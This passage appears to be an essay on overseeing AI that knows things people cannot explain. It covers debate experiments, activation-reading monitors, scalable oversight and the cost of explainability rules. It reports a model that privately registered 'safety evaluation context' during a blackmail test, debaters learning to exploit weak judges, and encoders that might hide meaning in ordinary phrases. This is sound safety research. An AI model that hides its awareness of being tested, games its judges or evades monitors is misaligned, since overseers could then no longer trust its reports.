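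Even so, people remain far behind at go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human rating at no more than 3,900 on the Elo scale, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one, so a gap of 1,285 points gives the best human about one win in 1,600 games. Some of this gap exists because a program can examine far more continuations than a person can, so even a player who shared all of the program's concepts would still lose.

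The records also cannot show whether professionals understood the new moves or copied them because a program rated them highly. The difference would matter for a debate judge, because a player who has only memorised a good opening cannot tell whether a debater is applying the same idea correctly in an unfamiliar position.

### A discovery that fits in a sentence

People can pass on what an AI has found without further help from it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,155 people who earned points by moving through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept several early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy in less than five minutes, but only one of the 600 people in groups without machines did.

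In 15 other groups, the first generation consisted of five people and three trained programs. Later generations contained only people, who each chose someone from the previous generation to watch. They could see how many points each candidate had scored but did not know which were programs. In nine of the groups, the strategy survived through all four later generations. About 30% to 50% of the people in each of these generations described it in writing, although nobody had explained it to them.

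These people already had the concept they needed, since everyone understands giving up a little now to gain more later, but they had overlooked the strategy because they avoided losses. An AI debater could have explained it in one sentence. High scores also helped the strategy spread, since 86.7% of participants chose to watch the highest-scoring candidate. Brinkmann and colleagues place AlphaFold at the other extreme. Biologists use its predictions, but its success has not yet given them new intuitions about how proteins fold.

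An idea that takes effort to learn may still be worth learning when many decisions depend on it. Suppose a doctor needs 100 hours to learn a new sign of liver disease from examples. That is far too long for a single debate, but if the doctor then judges 6,000 debates in which the sign matters, the learning time averages one minute per debate.

### Turning a network's activity into words

Developers can also try to read a model's knowledge from its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that uses two other language models. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations match the originals, which favours descriptions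 that contain a lot of information about the original activations.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Because the two models learn together, they could come to use an ordinary phrase as a code for something else, and the activations would still match. Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training, and AI investigators given them did better at finding out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

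Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method in safety tests. In one, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and did not write that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, suspicion of being tested appeared in the descriptions more than 5% of the time, while in most of the 16 the model's own text almost never mentioned it.

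The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that decoded descriptions can also contain false claims and can vary with the part of the network that researchers examine. It recommends confirming a repeated theme by other means before treating it as a finding. It also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions, since the model might learn to produce them without becoming harmless.

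*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic now prioritizes this work over its older aim of fully understanding how networks operate. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it does. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) describes a similar change of priorities that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

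The auditors in these tests lacked information. The model had left "This may be a test" out of its text, though anyone could have understood that thought. The method therefore addresses the problem of Alice's mood, where a model contains a plain fact that nobody can get it to report. With the factory AI, the method could reveal the heuristic behind the visit to pump 7 but, like a chain-of-thought monitor, might not explain it.

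A new concept might be lost when it is put into ordinary language. Schut and colleagues point out that any such description will resemble ideas people already have, because its words stand for those ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. They used chess puzzles partly to avoid this problem. A description such as "the patient's blood looks wrong in a familiar way" might help a second model rebuild the activations but give a doctor nothing to check.

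### Judges who could not see the text

Debate is meant to lead judges to the right verdict whether or not they learn what the debaters know. Early experiments mostly used judges who lacked information, and had them answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped both people and weaker models. Verdicts also became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness.

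But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, so some of the benefit came from debaters finding and quoting the right passage. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave model judges the same information as the debaters in subjects that included mathematics and programming. Debate brought smaller gains over consultancy in this setting, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

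### Judges who could not solve the problem

In the 2026 study of debate as a reward for stronger models, the judges also had all the information but lacked skill. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In debate, a critic as strong as the proposer could agree or disagree, while in consultancy there was no critic. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

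The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a judge's performance on correct answers and on incorrect ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most of the answers are right.

| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
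| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. This helps in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat its mistake.

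Debate helped when the critic was better than the lone judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Once a critic took part, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability.

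If judges benefit from a critic only when they can test the objection, debate will help least when the objection depends on an unexplained heuristic, such as one based on a concept people lack. A judge can run a program to test the claim that it fails on a particular input, but has no similar way to test the claim that a patient's blood resembles that of earlier patients who fell ill.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Developers could therefore save money by asking for a single criticism. But the theoretical case for debate depends on many rounds, each narrowing a dispute too large for the judge. These tasks were small enough for one good objection to settle, so they did not test whether models can carry out the longer process.

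More accurate verdicts also don't guarantee that training will produce a better model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites another 2026 study, in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that debate training led to less exploitation than training with an ordinary AI judge. Neither result concerns knowledge that people lack the concepts to understand, since researchers can check answers in mathematics.

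### Judges who began with the wrong facts

The October 2026 experiments on human and model judges used subjects such as supersonic airliners and mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a subject. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate. In all, 507 people took part across five versions of the experiment, including debate, consultancy and group discussion.

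In the main debate version, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Comparing these changes somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. If debate had only made them drop their mistaken beliefs and guess at random, they would still have gained almost 9 of the 16 points. After hearing the arguments, the debate judges were about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy judges.

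People still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, too often for their verdicts to be a dependable reward. Developers might use only the verdicts that judges are confident in. Across debates with and without a later group discussion, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Group discussion after the debate did not help.

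Results for model judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably already knew many of the facts, so debate could add little. When the researchers instructed models to begin with particular beliefs, half of which were false, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but three other large models did not.

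Discussion could also lead judges in panels of identical models to abandon correct answers. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Developers who replace a human judge with several copies of one model may therefore make that model's errors harder to correct.

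The human judges lacked information, and some held false beliefs, but they did not need new concepts. Anyone can understand the claim that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, and a debater can support it by describing a flight. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs about facts like these, although the researchers wrote the statements and did not have experts check them.

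### What happens as the debaters get stronger

Oversight may become less effective as the difference in ability grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examined this using four games, including debate and finding faults deliberately planted in computer code, and rated overseers and the systems they oversaw on an Elo scale. According to the May 2026 study's summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given difference in rating, but all the rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

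Their measure allows for nested oversight, in which people use a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, then use that one to oversee a still stronger one. Smaller steps between models make each stage easier but add stages at which oversight can fail. If each stage has an independent 95% chance of success, a chain of five succeeds 77% of the time and a chain of 20 only 36%. Smaller steps therefore help only if they raise the success rate at each stage enough to offset the longer chain.

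An Elo rating combines everything that helps a player win. An overseer might be 400 points behind because it calculates less deeply or because it lacks an idea. More time would help it calculate more deeply but might not give it the idea. A curve that relates success to Elo therefore can't show whether oversight fails because of unexplained concepts.

### A debate over a chess move

Researchers could use the AlphaZero puzzles to test debate with judges who lack a concept. In one puzzle, White seems to have a strong attack on the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The retreat relieves the pressure on Black and takes many moves to show its benefit, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

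Researchers could have Alice argue for the retreat and Bob for the capture before judges who are good club players. One group would see only the position and the two moves. A second group would also hear the debate. A third would first study other puzzles that illustrate the same concept, and a fourth would do both. A chess program would supply the correct answers. If the second group did as well as the third, debate would have made up for the missing concept without teaching it. If only the judges who had studied the puzzles did well, people would have to learn the concept before they could judge arguments that depend on it.

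Alice could defend the retreat by showing how play might continue after each move. If Bob's capture soon lost a piece, the judge would see why it was a mistake. But AlphaZero's plan is slow, and the continuation might end in a position that looks level to anyone who doesn't already judge the placement of the pieces as AlphaZero does. Alice would then have to show more moves, and Bob could choose a different reply at every turn.

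Chess also suits debate because Alice can in principle play on until somebody wins, however long the argument, and any judge can recognise checkmate. A model that predicts liver failure from hundreds of blood measurements has no comparable sequence of moves to show. People can judge its prediction by what happened to earlier patients, or wait to see what happens to this one.

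## When the cost could be borne

In the imagined experiment on medical records, a model that had to convince a judge found 50 of every 100 patients who later developed liver failure, while an unrestricted model found 80. Suppose doctors working without AI would find 40. For every 100 such patients, a hospital that adopts the restricted model finds ten more than before, but thirty fewer than it would with the unrestricted one. If the regulator would never approve the unrestricted model, the restricted one is a clear improvement. But if another hospital already uses the unrestricted model safely, the managers will find it hard to justify missing those thirty patients.

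The people harmed by the rule may also have no say in it. Patients bear the missed diagnoses, while everyone benefits from keeping AI under human oversight, including people who never enter the hospital. The hospital will keep missing extra diagnoses until doctors learn the pattern behind the predictions, so the total harm depends on whether that takes two years or never happens.

An AI developer has to consider what happens if a rival builds advanced AI instead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of a developer who sees an 80% chance that things go well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The same figures can be applied to a limit on unexplained knowledge. Suppose the limit raises the developer's own chance of success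 to 95%, but with probability *p* it lets a rival take the lead. The overall chance is 0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, which exceeds 80% as long as *p* is below about 43%. If the limit raises the developer's own chance only to 82%, *p* has to stay below about 9%. How much risk of losing the lead a developer should accept therefore depends on how much the limit improves safety, which nobody has measured.

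### Converting a tax into months

Falling behind is easier to judge in months than in percentages. The following conversion is a simple illustration, not a published forecast. Effective computing counts better algorithms as well as more machines, so a method that gets the same result from half the computing doubles it. Suppose the effective computing that a developer can afford doubles every *T* months. With an alignment tax of *t*, the developer needs 1 + *t* times as much as an unrestricted rival. It can match the rival's present system once its effective computing has grown by that factor, which takes

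*T* × log₂(1 + *t*) months.

| Tax | Delay if *T* is 6 months | Delay if *T* is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| 40% | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 900% | 19.9 months | 10 months |

A large tax causes less delay than its size suggests, because repeated doubling soon makes up for it. A tax of 900% is nine times as large as one of 100% but causes only about 3.3 times the delay.

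*T* has no fixed value. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two before. This is a reason not to treat *T* as constant, though it does not give a value for *T*, because the index measures ability rather than computing. Outsiders can also misjudge *T* by counting machines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outside estimates assumed.

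Faster progress shortens a delay caused by computing, but it makes a fixed delay set the developer further back. If human judges need three months to hold their debates, the developer falls half a doubling behind when the doubling time *T* is six months and a whole doubling behind when *T* is three months.

The conversion also assumes that the careful developer improves as quickly as its rivals. That may not hold once AI systems do much of the research, since a developer with weaker systems gets weaker help. Suppose the rival's effective computing doubles every 5.5 months and the careful developer's every 6. After five years, the careful developer's original delay would have grown by about 5.5 months.

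A capability ceiling can't be expressed as a fixed delay in months. Suppose the restricted medical model levels off at 55 patients in 100, however much computing the researchers add. Then no value of *t* works in the formula. If the unrestricted model reached 55 in January 2027, the restricted one is a year behind in January 2028 and five years behind in January 2032. The gap stops growing only if the unrestricted model also reaches a limit, or if people learn the missing concept and the ceiling rises.

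### A lead longer than the delay

A developer that is ahead can use part of its lead for explanations. Inverting the formula gives the largest tax that a lead of *L* months can cover, 2^(*L*/*T*) − 1. If *T* is six months, a three-month lead covers a tax of 41%, a six-month lead 100%, and a one-year lead 300%.

Actual leads are near the short end of that range. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November 2026 that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *The sample efficiency black hole* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that models with public weights trail the best closed ones by four months. It attributes this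 short gap to training data, which competitors can extract by questioning a public model, but they cannot copy a training trick they never see. If that is right, a leading developer can't easily extend its lead by keeping its methods secret.

Leads of this size would cover the smaller taxes in the table but not a tax of 900%. Even a sufficient lead would leave little time for other safety work if the developer spent all of it on explanations.

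Whether a few months matter depends on what decides the contest. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes a system's performance, its cost and the date when it is ready. It imagines a future in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves so rapidly that its owners win outright. In that future, a project whose system would be twice as capable at half the price would still lose if it took 100 days longer. With *T* at six months, a tax of about 46% would cause that delay. If the economy instead changes gradually over several decades, the date hardly matters, but a system that is permanently more expensive or less able falls behind its competitors.

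Kokotajlo's example of rapid improvement also shows when a developer could accept a ceiling. Amplification, which shares debate's limitations, might produce a weaker system than the developer's rivals have. Kokotajlo points out that this is no problem if the system is still above the level at which rapid improvement begins. So a ceiling may be harmless when one task decides the outcome and the ceiling is above the level required for that task. But Kokotajlo also describes a conflict lasting almost ten years in which the faction with the cleverest strategy wins. In that conflict, a faction whose advisers have a ceiling would be at a disadvantage, however high the ceiling, if the other side's advisers had none.

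Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that any country's lead is long enough for safety in general. Lifland argues that making the risks of superintelligent AI very small would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is likely necessary. If researchers still need a way to explain learned heuristics, which no debate protocol yet provides, a lead of a few months gives them little time to find one.

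### Work that does not have to win customers

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that how large a tax a developer can bear depends on how it uses the system. Customers who buy access to a model can easily switch suppliers, so Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a competitive market. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer such measures and became more widely used. Leike adds that the products also differed in other ways, so the safety measures may not explain why the competitors were used more.

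A monopoly would still face some of the pressure. A weaker model is worth less to customers even if they have no alternative, and each day of delay costs the company sales.

Alignment research is different because developers can share the results, and everyone gains if a rival's AI is better aligned. An AI that does this research doesn't have to compete with other products. Leike supposes that the computing for such work would cost 1% of what it costs to develop the next AI system. A tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. Leike concludes that a tax of 10 or even 100 times might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. A 100-fold tax would raise a starting cost of 1% to 101%, about the cost of developing the new system, but it would raise a starting cost of 0.1% to only about 10%.

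The example assumes that each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work and that the tax does not rise much from one generation to the next. If the tax rises, the costs compound. Leike also considers the case where researchers need only one solution that works for all later systems. In that case, the tax matters only if it pushes the total cost beyond what humanity can raise in time.

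Spending more money cannot always make up for the lost time, because some steps have to happen in sequence. A developer can run a hundred separate attempts at a problem at once on a hundred machines. But if a model needs a single chain of reasoning that is eleven times as long, or judges have to settle one dispute before the next can start, an experiment that used to take a week takes eleven weeks. Leike warns that delays still matter in alignment research, because developers would have to slow down or pause if it fell behind AI progress.

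Limiting AI to knowledge it can explain could also hurt alignment research, even when no customers are involved. An AI might predict from thousands of earlier experiments that a line of research will fail, without being able to explain why. Researchers who ignore the prediction may spend a year finding out. This delay is acceptable if other lines of research continue in parallel, but not if the whole field is waiting for the answer.

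### Explanations only for slow, high-stakes decisions

Developers could avoid most of the capability loss by asking for explanations only where no other safeguard is enough. Weather services accepted unexplained forecasts because they could check them within days. People can also tolerate occasional mistakes from an AI if the harm from each one is limited. The following examples sort decisions by whether people can check the results and whether the harm from a mistake is limited.

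| | Results arrive soon | Results arrive after years |
|---|---|---|
| One mistake does little harm | Choosing which pump to service: rely on the AI's record | Choosing research projects: give hunches a small part of the budget |
| One mistake does great harm | Issuing a storm warning: test the AI on past storms and run a second model beside it | Signing twenty-year electricity contracts: require an explanation |

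Suppose one decision in 50 belongs in the same category as the electricity contracts, and explaining it takes ten times the usual computing. If all decisions would otherwise need the same amount of computing, the total rises by 18%. If *T* is six months, the delay is about 1.4 months, compared with almost 20 months if the developer required an explanation for every decision.

The loss of capability should also be smaller for decisions whose results take a long time to appear, because an AI has few such results to learn from. This would not hold if skill at quick tasks carries over to slow ones. In the long conflict between factions that Kokotajlo describes, such skill could decide who wins, and limiting AI to knowledge it can explain would keep careful leaders from using it.

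Somebody also has to sort the decisions correctly. The drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000 looked like a case with quick results because a year-long trial had ended without a problem. Small decisions can also add up. An AI that orders one part at a time could make a factory dependent on a single supplier, though no one order would seem important enough to need an explanation. People would have to review the accumulated effect as well as each choice, which would make the limit more burdensome.

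### A rule that binds every competitor

If every company has to explain its decisions, none loses customers to a competitor that doesn't. Lenders already work under such rules. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under its implementing regulation, the lender can't merely say that the applicant's credit score was too low. In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice applied this right in 2025 to the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

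The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, a further right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The older credit and data protection laws are therefore better evidence of how such duties work.

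These duties require much less than explainable knowledge. An American lender has to name the main factors behind a refusal, but under official guidance on the regulation, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Suppose a model has learned that people who recently moved house and have two store cards often miss payments. The lender can cite "length of residence" and go on using the pattern, although nobody knows why it holds. The applicant learns enough to correct a wrong address, but not to judge whether the pattern is sound. To exclude unexplained knowledge, lawmakers would have to require reasons for the pattern itself, and lenders would then lose any accuracy that came from patterns they could not explain.

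Credit is also an unusually easy market to regulate. A lender has to do business where its borrowers are, and a rejected borrower has a reason to complain. When an AI chooses one battery design over another, no one has been rejected and so no one has that reason to complain, and the company can do the work in another country. A national rule would therefore protect careful lenders from careless competitors better than it would protect careful battery makers. Even a worldwide rule would only make the loss equal for all competitors without removing it, so the hospital would still miss its thirty patients.

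### What developers gave up in 2026

Several AI companies accepted or proposed limits on capability during 2026, which gives some idea of how much capability they will give up for safety. The clearest measurement comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while trying to keep the model's general programming skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that extended the frontier of hacking ability.

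Losing 9.5 percentage points in one skill is a significant sacrifice, because people who test their own systems' security would have used it. But the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, and Moonshot gave up something that many customers don't need. The company may also have had regulation in mind, because a week earlier China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot chose what to exclude by subject rather than by whether people could explain it. People understand hacking techniques well, and the model could still use any heuristic it had learned about other subjects.

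Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At a *T* of six months, that equals a tax of about 17%. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities for 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this promise hopelessly small. Halting all of the company's progress for two weeks would equal a tax of about 5%, and the actual tax is lower because the company's older models can continue the research.

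Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the six-week delay shows much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The post still concludes that Anthropic did delay something, since the company also described the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also cites Amodei's account of a larger sacrifice, in which Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. Four months would correspond to a tax of about 59%, well above the 10% that Leike thought might be too much. A leading company can evidently bear a tax of that size once, but a limit on unexplained knowledge would impose it again with every model.

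THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above capability and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so any loss of capability is still unmeasured. The code would also allow a model to finish a task using a pattern it could not explain, provided that it stayed within the rules and people could stop it.

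*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, came closest to the worry behind limiting AI to explainable knowledge. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed people, which developers could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They add that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They want shared standards so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage, and the same reasoning supports a rule that binds every competitor.

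Altman and Brockman favour basing such a rule on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports figures on a logarithmic scale of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and less than 0.8 for the newest models. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not settle what would count as well enough or who would verify it.

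In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data on behalf of Anthropic but criticised the measure used. Perplexity, which Kaplan calls pretraining loss, reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

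| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises two further objections. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, and would lose almost nothing by it. A limit on the first stage would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Faisal reports that Kaplan would rather track ability after training, whether models can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with external auditors working in the laboratories to verify the results.

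Kaplan did not reject shared limits, so two competing companies now support some form of them in principle. But a limit on how low pretraining loss can go would restrict how much a model learns from text, whether or not people could understand what it learned. The limit would allow a model with slightly higher loss to act on any number of unexplained heuristics, including those it picked up in reinforcement learning, and would forbid a model with slightly lower loss even if it could justify everything it did.

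Explainability would be harder to put into such an agreement because it has no figure like 0.89 for developers to compare. An auditor could count how often a judge accepts a model's reasons, but a company could raise that count with a translator that supplies convincing reasons after the fact. The auditor would have to test what the model's choices depend on, as the engineers would with pump 7. A competitor would have to allow such testing on its best model before anyone could trust that it was accepting the same loss of capability.
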